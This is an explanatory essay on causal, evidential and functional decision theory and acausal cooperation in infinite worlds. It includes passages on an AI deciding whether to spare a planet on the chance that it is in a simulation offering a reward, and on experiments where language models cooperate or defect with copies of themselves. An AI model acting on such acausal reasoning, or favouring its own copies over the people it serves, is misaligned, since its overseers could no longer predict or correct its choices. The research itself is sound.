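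Arif Ahmed's "betting on the past" (2014) removes the predictor. Bob has written down a proposition *P*, which is that the past state of the world was such as to cause the player to take Bet 2 now. She must choose one of two bets:

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether *P* is true or false, and she can't change the past, so Ahmed argues that CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the past didn't cause her to take Bet 2, so *P* is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2 and past events cause her choices, she wins $1. It seems irrational for her to choose a bet she knows she will lose.

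James Joyce, who defends CDT, has questioned whether this is a genuine decision problem. If the past has already settled which bet the player takes, it isn't clear that she has two options to compare. Other philosophers have amended the theory. Brian Hedden distinguishes what an act would cause from what would be true if one performed it. He argues that rational choice depends on the second, and his version of the theory doesn't recommend Bet 1.

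Andy Egan's psychopath button (2007) suggests that a follower of CDT may regret a choice as soon as she makes it. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would rather live with them than die, and he thinks only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 1 to him and his own death is worth −50. If he starts 99% sure that he isn't a psychopath, CDT gives pressing a value of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, and he presses. He then concludes that he is probably a psychopath and about to die.

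Causalists disagree about what their theory recommends here. Some say that Paul shouldn't stop at his first calculation, because leaning toward pressing the button should make him think it more likely that he is a psychopath. Once he puts that chance at 1 in 51, pressing is worth no more than not pressing. Timothy Luke Williamson instead defends pressing.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) showed how a seller could exploit a buyer who follows causal decision theory (CDT). The seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At most one box can be empty, so the buyer must think at least one has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. Under CDT, the buyer values that box at $1.50 or more and so buys it. But whichever box the buyer chooses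 has a 75% chance of being empty, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average.

Now suppose the seller predicts on Sunday and makes the offer on Tuesday. On Monday the seller promises to withdraw the offer if the buyer pays 20 cents. The buyer foresees that she will otherwise buy a box and probably lose money, so she pays. She could have kept her money by declining both offers. Philosophers call a set of offers that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book".

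One reply is that an agent should choose a plan and then carry it out. A buyer who decides on Monday to buy nothing avoids the trap, even though on Tuesday one of the boxes looks worth more than its price. Planning this way protects a CDT agent from the seller but doesn't give it a reason to practice ECL, because a plan to help distant strangers has no more causal effect on them than a single act of help.

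### Problems for evidential decision theory

Evidentialists answer the smoking lesion problem with the "tickle defense". If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, Susan can notice the desire before she decides. The desire is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she knows she has the desire, smoking is no further evidence, so EDT recommends smoking.

The same defense might weaken the case for ECL. A person who notices that she is inclined to cooperate may already have most of the evidence about similar agents that her choice would provide, so the choice itself would add little. An evidentialist can answer that distant agents resemble her in how they finish deliberating, which she can't observe in advance. This answer is convincing for an exact twin, but less so for an alien who shares only some of her reasoning.

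The tickle defense doesn't help with "XOR blackmail", a case that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, reliable predictor then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 and explaining that it sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. If she pays, she can infer that there are no termites, so under EDT she should pay, even though paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

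Suppose 1% of houses have termites. A homeowner who would pay receives the letter whenever her house is sound, and she loses $10,990 on average. One who would refuse receives it only when her house has termites, and she loses $10,000 on average. Being willing to pay brings more letters but doesn't reduce the risk of termites. CDT and functional decision theory (FDT) both recommend refusing. So does EDT combined with updatelessness, because refusing is the better policy to adopt before any letter arrives. Ahmed defends EDT's answer.

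Isaacs and Levinstein think they have a clearer example of news management. John's captors flip a fair coin and will free him on heads and torture him on tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds. It is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he sees red now.

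A red light means a 90% chance of torture if he is someone who refuses to pay. If he is someone who pays, the light may come from the rigged device, so it is weaker evidence of torture. The chance then falls to about 87% if he weights each possible history by the number of red lights in it. Under EDT, he should pay if he fears torture enough, even though paying only weakens the evidence of torture. It doesn't affect the coin, and he has no later decision to protect.

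The argument depends on a disputed view of how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. If seeing red now tells John only that he sees red at least once, the chance of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so EDT tells him to keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge this problem and also describe a version with twins instead of memory loss.

They don't claim that cooperating with a twin is ostrich-like. FDT recommends one-boxing without managing the news, so they consider Newcomb's problem a poor test of Lewis's charge. Someone who rejects EDT because of John's case can therefore still cooperate with her twin, but she needs FDT or a similar theory to justify doing so.

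### Problems for functional decision theory

FDT's formula looks like CDT's, except that an agent's influence extends to wherever her decision procedure runs. John's coin doesn't run his decision procedure, so under FDT he shouldn't pay.

In the best-known example from William MacAskill's 2019 critique of FDT, a person must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right box, and left a note telling her so. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends taking the left box, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb in it. MacAskill considers it plainly irrational to knowingly choose to burn to death. Defenders of FDT accept the recommendation and say that one should judge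 the whole policy, which saves $100 in practically every case.

MacAskill also imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when an ordinary calculator would not. It may be computing the negative of each answer, or its makers may use the sign differently. MacAskill argues that no physical fact determines which algorithm it runs. If that is right, there may also be no fact about whether a distant alien runs the same decision procedure as a human, and without such a fact FDT cannot recommend helping the alien.

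Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that functional decision theory (FDT) can recommend ruining one's own life for no benefit. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and will go on existing whether or not he has them.

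Even someone who accepts these verdicts may not be able to derive ECL from FDT. FDT has no precise formal statement that covers agents who are similar but not identical. Its supporters presumably want it to recommend helping a near-twin, but they may need a new theory to get that result. Sylvester Kollin argued in 2022 that FDT might not support the broad cooperation that ECL requires.

In 2026 a commenter under the forum post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* concluded from such problems that no formal decision theory inspires confidence or is even free of clearly serious flaws, so nobody can yet derive acausal trade from one. Another participant replied that one can know murder is wrong without having solved ethics, and that many plausible decision theories might support acausal trade. The first commenter doubted that humans can survey the plausible theories, arguing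 that for half a century nobody in the field thought to investigate updatelessness.

The analogy with murder works for exact twins, because many people are more confident that twins should help each other than they are in any decision theory. But they have no such firm judgment about whether to help a civilization that shares a tenth of their reasoning and none of their history. There they have to rely on a decision theory, and EDT and FDT may give different answers.

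### Which dealings need which theory

| Dealing | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECL with similar but not identical agents | No | Yes, if the correlations are strong enough | Disputed |
| Help in return for a distant agent's help, if that agent predicts one's choice | No | Yes, unless one already knows what the other agent did | Yes, if the prediction depends on one's procedure |
| The same deal after learning what the other agent did | No | No, unless updateless | Yes, in the form its proponents usually defend |
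| Complying with a possible simulator's offer | Yes, if the reward is large enough | Yes, if the reward is large enough | Yes, if the reward is large enough |

The last row reflects a claim in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* that even followers of CDT can trade through simulations. Suppose an AI would lose 1 unit of value by sparing a planet. It thinks there is a 2% chance that it is in a simulation run by someone who will reward it with goods worth 100 units if it spares the simulated planet. If it is in that simulation, its decision *causes* the reward. The expected gain is 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1, so CDT recommends sparing the planet.

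A similar argument can lead a causalist to one-box. If the predictor works by simulating the player, she may be the simulation. Suppose she considers this 50% likely and cares as much about the real player's money as about her own. One-boxing in the simulation causes the real player to find $1,000,000, and one-boxing in reality loses her $1,000. One-boxing therefore has an expected advantage of $499,500.

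But the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation only explains why it might accept the offer if it follows CDT, not why the simulator would make one. The simulator wants the AI in another universe to spare a real planet. If the simulator follows CDT, it has no reason to run the simulation or pay the reward, since neither can affect that planet. It would need to follow another decision theory, or suspect that it is itself in a simulation whose makers reward such payments.

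Causalists can also cooperate with strangers who share their values. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* notes that two prisoners who each want the largest total payoff, no matter who gets it, should both stay silent even under causal decision theory. The disputed theories matter when agents have different goals, which is also when they have something to trade.

A follower of CDT may have a further reason to cooperate with future branches in the many-worlds interpretation. If she commits herself now, she causes her successors in every later branch to keep the commitment. She can't do the same for branches that split off long ago, or for civilizations beyond the cosmic event horizon.

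### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that an altruist who is unsure which theory is correct should usually act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely. The existence of correlated agents raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. Suppose helping is better by 1,000,000 units if EDT is correct, and refusing is better by 1 unit if CDT is correct. With only 1% credence in EDT, the expected gain from helping is

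0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 1 = 9,999.01.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" gives an example with much smaller stakes. A transparent box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and an opaque box contains ten doses or none. With a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives in expectation than two-boxing under EDT, while two-boxing saves one more under CDT. Someone with 1% credence in EDT should one-box if correlated agents multiply the stakes under EDT by more than 11.25. It is enough to have 1,025 agents facing similar problems if that person's choice makes each of them one percentage point more likely to one-box.

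The wager assumes that a person should hedge when she is unsure how to make decisions. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a case in which one-boxing probably saves a million lives if EDT is right, and two-boxing gains only a stick of gum if CDT is right. Most people would one-box here, but two-boxing seems right when the stakes are reversed. It also seems reasonable to pay $5 for a book that proves which theory is correct before making a life-or-death choice. Someone who should just follow the correct theory would have no reason to buy the book, because both theories recommend saving the $5 and choosing at once.

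But hedging leads to a regress. If people are uncertain about decision theories, they should presumably also be uncertain about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. One alternative to hedging is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely, in which case a person with 99% credence in CDT would ignore the wager. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume it has some solution.

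They also need to compare stakes under the two theories, and they propose using the same values in both calculations, since EDT and CDT tell an agent how to pursue her values, not what to value. A life saved is then worth the same under either theory. This comparison is more natural than one between, say, a moral theory that counts welfare and one that forbids certain acts.

A critic could object that this favors EDT merely because EDT counts more agents. She might instead normalize the theories so that the difference between the best and worst options is 1 under each. Helping would then have an expected value of 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 compared with refusing, and the wager would fail. But if she normalized each decision separately, she would have to treat the stick of gum as equal to a million lives. She could avoid that by setting the *average* stakes equal over many decisions. If correlated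 agents multiplied the stakes under EDT by 1,000 in every decision, that factor would then cancel out, and the wager would work only where the stakes under EDT were unusually high.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that using the same values doesn't always favor EDT. They imagine someone who can take $10,000 for charity from one box, or leave it in the hope of finding $20,000 in another. Her evil twin, who always chooses as she does, faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to an "anti-charity" that undoes the charity's work. The twin reduces the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while under CDT they stay at $10,000. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, because with a vast number of correlated agents it would be a striking coincidence if good and evil twins nearly canceled out.

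The *expected* stakes can be low even if the numbers of good and evil twins are unequal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that good twins outnumber evil twins by a million, and a 50% chance of the reverse. The agent doesn't know which group is larger, so her choice has no expected effect through the twins. A defender has to give a reason to expect more good twins. One reason is that the agent herself is a known example of someone with her values who reasons as she does. Another is that values and ways of making decisions are probably correlated.

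That second reason makes the wager less useful to ECL. If most agents correlated with her share her values, the stakes under EDT are enormous but may favor promoting those values over helping strangers. The wager gives her a reason to take correlations seriously, but whether she should compromise with other values still depends on how strongly she is correlated with agents who hold them.

Wagers of this kind can also be compared to Pascal's mugging. With stakes of 1,000,000 to 1, the wager succeeds at any credence in EDT above about one in a million. With stakes of 10^16 to 1, a credence of about 10^−16 would be enough, so a person would be acting on a theory she considers absurd. (If the stakes are infinite, and comparable at all, any credence above zero might do.) Defenders of ECL tend to be uncomfortable with this too, but they don't think anyone should be that confident in CDT. A 1% credence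 in EDT is modest when so many philosophers favor one-boxing. If someone with that credence sees only a 10% chance that the correlations favor helping, and expects no acausal effect otherwise, her expected gain in the first example is still about 999. She can accept this wager and still reject wagers that depend on tiny probabilities.

### Which theory powerful agents will use

Whether acausal trade is rational is a separate question from whether it happens. If many powerful agents follow EDT, they may trade with each other even if CDT is correct. But there will be few trading partners if nearly everyone follows CDT, even if EDT is correct.

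Causal decision theory (CDT) gives an agent no reason to become a partner in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), even if following CDT leaves the agent worse off. An agent that follows CDT has a reason to change how it decides if predictors will examine it later, because the change would cause predictions that benefit it. But distant civilizations never observe the agent, so the change would bring no causal benefit there.

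Language models offer limited evidence about what AI systems might do. In December 2024, Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about decision theory. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* summarizes their finding that models that understood decision theory better, or scored higher on general tests, were more likely to favor one-boxing.

Later work has extended the dataset, now called DTBench. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 questions that test understanding and another 130 about attitudes. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the understanding questions correctly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, leaves the attitude questions out of its scores because they have no objectively correct answers. High scores therefore show that a model can work out what each theory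 recommends, but not that it has found the right theory.

The link between capability and favoring EDT has persisted, though its strength varies by developer. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody knows the cause. General capability predicts models' attitudes even after accounting for how well they understand each scenario, which counts against the idea that more capable models might just apply a shared bias toward EDT more competently. The more capable models may have learned the preference from internet forums where one-boxing is popular.

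The benchmark hardly distinguishes EDT from FDT. Cooper examined 17 questions on which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with EDT, and thought that EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of them. When asked directly, models usually say they prefer FDT or an updateless theory, so they may be less willing to act on a correlation that doesn't come from a shared procedure.

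Models' stated views can also be shallow. In June 2025 jacktlab reported in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* that every model tested chose one box. But cooperating with a twin seemed less popular in preliminary tests, although the two problems are very similar. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that seven newer models also all chose one box. When asked whether they would change their minds if the opaque box held at most $1,001, two switched to taking both boxes, one declined to answer, and four kept to one box. With $1,000 in the transparent box and a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing is then worth about $991 and two-boxing $1,010, so EDT recommends taking both. The four that kept to one box weren't following EDT's calculation unless they assumed a predictor that is right more than 99.95% of the time.

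Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices instead of opinions by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and telling them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated mostly did so to improve their own payoff.

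These results fit ECL's assumption that agents help when they think the other player resembles them. However, Kundu and colleagues ran only ten trials for each decision, and they gave the models a similarity score, which a distant civilization could not provide. Some models cooperated even when the score was random noise, so those models weren't carefully judging whether the score was evidence. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players, and ECL involves a vast number.

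Training may instead push models toward defection. In one experiment, researchers had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself and rewarded the answers that scored above their group's average. Mutual cooperation scored 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator −1. If 8 of 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator averages −0.07 points against the other 15 and each defector averages 1.07, so training strengthens defection, even though a group of cooperators would do better than a group of defectors.

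After training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, and developers are unlikely to use games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so exactly. But if ordinary training with several AI systems has even a weaker version of this effect, AI systems could come to follow CDT without their developers intending it.

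## The objection from infinite worlds and the lack of a measure

An infinite universe would almost guarantee that similar agents with other values exist, which seems to strengthen the case for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). But it could also leave undefined two quantities that the case relies on: the total good that a choice is evidence for, and the proportion of distant agents who hold certain values or would return a favor. Solving one of these problems may not solve the other.

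### Infinite totals

Nick Bostrom set out the first problem in a 2011 paper on infinite ethics. Suppose someone judges outcomes by adding up everything good in the universe and subtracting everything bad. If the universe contains infinite amounts of both, saving a thousand lives changes neither total. No act would then be better than any other, which Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

Taking correlations into account doesn't solve this problem if totals are compared using cardinal arithmetic, even if an agent's choice is evidence about infinitely many copies of herself. Suppose each copy gains 1 unit if they all defect and 2 if they all cooperate. In cardinal arithmetic, two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If they cooperate, copy 1 gets units 1 and 2, copy 2 gets units 3 and 4, and so on, so each unit can be paired with the copy that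 has the same number. The total is therefore the same as if each copy had gained 1 unit, and cooperating looks no better than defecting.

Trade between agents with different values adds another difficulty, because it involves losses as well as gains. Suppose there are infinitely many gains of 2 and infinitely many losses of 1. The total then depends on how they are grouped, even if every gain and loss is counted exactly once. Matching each gain with two losses gives a total of zero. Matching each gain with one loss leaves a surplus of 1 each time, so the total is infinite, and matching each gain with three losses makes it negative infinity.

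An agent who cares only about average welfare doesn't need an infinite total, but she still needs to know how often the gains and losses occur, which raises the second problem.

### The same civilizations in two orders

Imagine a universe with infinitely many A-civilizations and infinitely many B-civilizations, which have different values. Under a proposed deal, each A-civilization gives up 1 unit of A-value, and each B-civilization supplies 2 units of A-value. To find out whether the deal increases A-value, one could list the civilizations and calculate the average change in A-value over longer and longer stretches of the list.

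| Repeating pattern | Share that are A | A-value given up per civilization | A-value supplied per civilization | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| A, A, A, B | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The first list begins A1, B1, A2, B2. The second begins A1, A2, A3, B1, A4, A5, A6, B2. Every civilization appears exactly once in each list, so both lists describe the same universe. A-values break even on the deal when two thirds of the civilizations are A. They gain according to the first list, where half are A, and lose according to the second, where three quarters are. Other lists can produce any share from 0 to 1.

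A measure would solve this problem by giving civilizations weights, which would define their proportions. Treutlein's condition for a worthwhile deal includes the probability that another agent is of the other type. In an infinite world, that probability has no definite value without a measure.

Commenters discussing Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* give a simpler example. Someone throws numbered tennis balls into a room, one every second, while someone else throws one out every two seconds. After infinite time, all the odd-numbered balls are left if the second person removes balls 2, 4, 6 and so on, but none are left if she removes balls 1, 2, 3 and so on. One commenter quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that such paradoxes come from taking a limit without specifying how to approach it. On this view, the question about the A-civilizations has no answer until someone specifies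 the order. Another participant objects that even with a fixed order for each case, it seems wrong that merely rearranging a world could make it better or worse.

Traders can tolerate some disagreement about the order. Suppose each side can produce 2 units for the other for each unit of its own value that it gives up, and everyone would follow the deal. Each A-civilization gives up 1 unit, and each B-civilization gives up *y*. With the first list, both sides gain if *y* is between 0.5 and 2. With the second, both gain if *y* is between 1.5 and 6. A deal with *y* = 1.75 therefore benefits both sides on either list.

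This works because the ratio of A-civilizations to B-civilizations differs by only a factor of 3 between the lists. With these numbers, a single deal can cover any range of ratios smaller than a factor of 4. No deal can cover every possible list, so traders need a reason to rule out most of them, though they don't need an exact measure.

### From physical space to mathematical worlds

In an infinite space with similar contents throughout, distance suggests a natural way to order civilizations. As a sphere around any point grows, the share of A-civilizations inside it approaches the same value wherever the center is. An agent who believes she lives in such a space therefore has good reason to ignore a list that includes three distant A-civilizations for every B-civilization. If her region is typical, she could also learn something about the rest of the space by surveying the civilizations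 within reach.

In eternal inflation, new universes form at an accelerating rate, and everything that can happen in them happens infinitely often. There is no obvious order in which to count these events. To say which observations are typical, cosmologists have to cut the process off at some point, count the observations up to there, and see what the proportions approach as they move the cutoff further out. Different ways of choosing the cutoff give different probabilities, and cosmologists haven't agreed on which to use. They call this the measure problem.

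In a simplified model, the number of new universes doubles at every step. Each universe produces one A-civilization one step after it forms and one B-civilization three steps after it forms. If we count whole universes, half of all civilizations are A. If we count only the civilizations that have appeared by some cutoff time, about 80% are A, because many universes are still too young to contain a B-civilization. That percentage doesn't fall as the cutoff gets later. In the deal above, A-values gain 0.5 per civilization under the first method and lose 0.4 under the second.

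Cosmologists need a measure to test their theories, so they may find one that traders could use too. But a measure that correctly predicts what an observer will see doesn't necessarily determine how much weight she should give to other observers' welfare. The problem is less serious for trade between branches in the many-worlds interpretation than for trade in eternal inflation, because quantum mechanics already supplies weights for the branches, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of experimental results. An agent must still decide whether to value outcomes in proportion to those weights.

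The difficulty is greatest in a mathematical multiverse. Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists as a physical world. These worlds don't share a space in which to draw spheres, and no common physics assigns them weights. To decide which worlds matter more, a trader would need a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities to the possible worlds.

A common suggestion is to give simpler worlds more weight, as in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favors the hypotheses with the shortest computer programs. One skeptic on LessWrong objects that the best argument for this method is that it predicts observations well, which doesn't justify using it to weight worlds that never affect anyone's observations. The skeptic adds that the method depends on a choice of computer, which may depend on the laws of physics, and those differ between worlds.

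Skeptics also doubt whether such worlds exist in a sense that matters. A keyboard and the square root of two both exist, but not in the same sense. Someone can accept that galaxies beyond the cosmic event horizon are as real as nearby ones and still see no reason to make sacrifices for the inhabitants of a purely mathematical world. Defenders suggest using a prior based on the physics of one's own universe, which makes the task easier but leaves out most of the mathematical multiverse.

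### Adding up value outward

Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare infinite worlds. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* (2018) identifies expansionism as the leading one. An expansionist adds up local value in a particular order and compares the running totals. In Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan's 1997 version, one world is better than another if its total is higher in every sufficiently large region around a starting point.

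This rule solves the problem of the copies. A region containing a million copies has 2 million units if they cooperate and 1 million if they defect, and the total remains higher with cooperation as the region grows. If A-civilizations and B-civilizations are equally common throughout space, the rule also favors the example deal, because large regions gain about 0.5 units per civilization.

However, the rule compares worlds, while an agent must choose between acts with uncertain results. Suppose helping makes every large region 3 units better with probability 1/2 and 1 unit worse otherwise. The rule then doesn't determine whether she should help. Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, proposes comparing expected values. Helping raises the expected value of every large region by 1, so it is the better act. This version of expansionism lets an agent use the probabilities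 that EDT provides.

The main drawback of expansionism is that it makes value depend on where people are. Suppose infinitely many people are happy and infinitely many are miserable. If space contains three happy people for every miserable one, total welfare within a region grows as the region expands. Moving the same people around can produce three miserable people for every happy one, so the total falls instead. An expansionist considers the first world better, although nobody's welfare has changed. This violates the Pareto principle, under which two worlds with the same people are equally good if each person is equally well off in both.

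Expansionism also requires a space in which a region can grow outward. Observers moving relative to one another can disagree about distances and durations, so a growing sphere has no obvious counterpart in spacetime. One contributor to the discussion of *On infinite ethics* notes that the approach assumes a particular causal structure. A region growing outward from Earth would never include a mathematical world that has no spatial relation to Earth.

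Density views divide the value in each region by its volume before taking the limit. They give finite figures, but any finite change vanishes when spread over an infinite volume, so saving a million lives in one place counts for nothing. An evidentialist can avoid this result if her choice is evidence about what copies of her do throughout space, because their choices together change the density. A follower of CDT who adopted a density view would again be paralyzed unless her acts had infinitely many effects.

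Another way to get finite totals is to give later items on a list slightly less weight, calculate the sum, and then let the discount shrink toward zero. One commenter compares the discount to a small chance that the universe will be destroyed at each step. In the two-list example, the weighted total becomes large and positive for the first list and large and negative for the second, so the result still depends on the order, which this method does not supply. Someone who kept a steep discount permanently would hardly care about distant places, and so would have little reason to trade with anyone there.

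### Weighting by description length

UDASSA (from "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption") is a proposal developed mainly in online discussions. It weights each observer by the length of the shortest computer program that picks her out. If that program is *n* bits long, her weight is roughly 2^−*n*, so someone who takes 110 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as someone who takes 100. With a suitable programming language, the weights of all observers add up to a finite number.

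UDASSA's weighting addresses both problems. If every person's welfare stays within some limit, the weighted total is finite, and gaining 2 is better than gaining 1. The weighting also gives traders in a mathematical multiverse well-defined proportions across worlds with no common space, which expansionism can't do.

Its weights depend on the programming language. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on ethics and philanthropy who considers it the best available contender, admits that choosing Python over Ruby would change whom he cares about. A program that translates between two languages limits how far their weights can differ, but a 100-bit translator still allows a factor of 2^100, about 10^30. Much smaller differences can turn a gain from a deal into a loss. If a change of language makes each B-civilization two bits longer to describe, its weight falls to a quarter of what it was. If A-civilizations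 had half the total weight before, they then have four fifths, and A-values go from gaining 0.5 to losing 0.4.

Two people with identical lives can also have very different weights because one is easier to locate. Someone living beside a unique landmark might count more than her copy in an ordinary place. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every object, so agents would have to approximate the weights. To make a deal, they would need similar enough approximations and description languages.

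### Infinite numbers that behave like ordinary ones

Bostrom also discusses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If there are *H* copies of an agent, where *H* is an infinite hyperreal number, their total gain is *H* when each gains 1 and 2*H*, a larger total, when each gains 2. An agent can also multiply these totals by probabilities to calculate expected values.

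The hyperreal total of an infinite list is defined from its running totals. The list +1, −1, +1, −1, ... has running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Its hyperreal total is 1 if the odd positions count as decisive and 0 if the even positions do. Mathematicians make this choice with an ultrafilter, which specifies consistently which infinite sets of positions are decisive, but there are many ultrafilters and no ethical basis for choosing one. Arntzenius presents his own approach as an alternative partly because of this arbitrariness.

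Hyperreals help even less with the problem of proportions. If *H* is the number of civilizations, the example deal totals about 0.5*H* on the first list and about −0.25*H* on the second, so precise arithmetic doesn't help the A-civilizations until they know which list to use.

### A wager with infinite stakes

"The Evidentialist's Wager" extends its argument to infinite worlds using Arntzenius's rule. As the region considered grows, it contains more correlated agents, so the stakes under EDT grow without limit while those under CDT stay the same.

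Suppose helping loses 1 unit of value under CDT but gains 1 unit per correlated agent under EDT. Someone with one-in-a-billion credence in EDT should help if the region being considered contains more than about a billion correlated agents. In an infinite universe with enough of these agents, every sufficiently large region does. A credence of 10^−30 only requires a larger region, so any credence above zero is enough. The exchange rate between the two theories doesn't matter either, as long as it is finite.

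The wager then seems to prove too much. Suppose someone has 1% credence in EDT and a credence of 10^−30 in a bizarre theory whose stakes grow with the square of the number of agents. In regions with more than 10^28 agents, the bizarre theory has the higher expected stakes, so it determines what she should do. An agent who follows the wager without limiting the influence of tiny probabilities will act on whichever theory's stakes grow fastest, however implausible it is.

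The infinite version also assumes that every sufficiently large region contains more agents who choose as she does than agents who choose the opposite. Both groups may be infinite, so to check this she has to compare their shares in an ordering of space rather than their totals. The wager therefore relies on a measure as well.

The wager's proponents acknowledge that their rule conflicts with Pareto. Amanda Askell argued in 2018 that Pareto, together with other plausible assumptions, leads to widespread incomparability, meaning that in many pairs of infinite worlds, neither world is better and the two aren't equally good. The proponents therefore conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably adopt a view that supports the wager, while someone who accepts incomparability can resist the wager.

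### Whether everyone has this problem

Defenders of ECL often reply that infinite ethics is a problem for everyone. Many moral theories run into paradoxes in an infinite universe, and ignoring ECL doesn't avoid them. Someone who still thinks it worthwhile to save a life must expect some solution to exist, and the same solution may work for ECL.

This reply is much stronger for acts with finitely many effects. A follower of CDT deciding whether to save a life can compare what happens if she does with what happens if she doesn't. The rest of the universe is the same in both cases, so she can ignore it, and the finitely many differences have the same sum in any order. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, under many extensions of ordinary ethics to infinite worlds, people who can predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe can reason as if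 only that part existed.

In an infinite universe, the cosmic event horizon would limit an agent's causal influence, but it wouldn't limit correlations in the same way. If her choice is evidence about infinitely many distant agents, infinitely many places differ between the case where she makes that choice and the case where she doesn't. She can no longer get a finite sum by ignoring the places that stay the same.

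Still, the effects that CDT counts may not be finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson describe improbable but possible physical scenarios in which actions have infinite predictable effects on the far future. They think these scenarios leave substantial problems unsolved. An agent who maximizes expected value without limits can't dismiss them just because they are unlikely.

An evidentialist still faces infinities if she declines to practice ECL. If she gives money to a local charity, her infinitely many copies give to theirs. But when all of them share her values and each does some good, every term in the sum is positive, so giving comes out better under any ordering. A compromise with other values includes losses in some places and gains in others, so whether it comes out better can depend on the ordering, as in the two-list example.

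This difference is a matter of degree. Some agents who make the same choice as a charitable donor might have opposite values, so her sum could include losses too. If agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, as DiGiovanni suspects, the sum for ordinary altruism includes few losses. ECL is worthwhile only if there are many partners with different values, so the order of the sum is a particular problem for it.

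### Why some researchers ignore unreachable infinities

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *Limits to Value* that infinite value is irrelevant to actual decisions. The parts of the universe that an agent can't causally influence may be infinite, but she can leave them out as long as she cares about the causal impact of her decisions.

This gives a follower of CDT good reason not to worry about paralysis in those cases, though she already had no reason to practice ECL. An evidentialist disputes the condition, so the argument can't show that she should ignore unreachable places.

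Sandberg and Manheim also argue that physical limits on evidence and computation keep decision-makers from using infinitely large values or infinitely small probabilities. They consider an event's probability meaningless for decisions if no possible observation could convince someone that the event had occurred. They propose a generous limit on the strength of evidence, based on the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe. This limit would rule out wagers on outcomes with infinitesimal probabilities but still allow a wager on an outcome with a credence of one in a billion.

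The stakes can be infinite even if every mind is finite. "Help others when the benefit is large enough" is a short instruction, and infinitely many civilizations could follow it. Each would store a finite amount of information, but their actions would have no finite total. In discussing non-causal decision theories, Sandberg and Manheim reply that the universe may be large but finite, even including the part we can't reach, so dealings with unreachable beings need not involve infinities. They also allow that the universe may be infinite.

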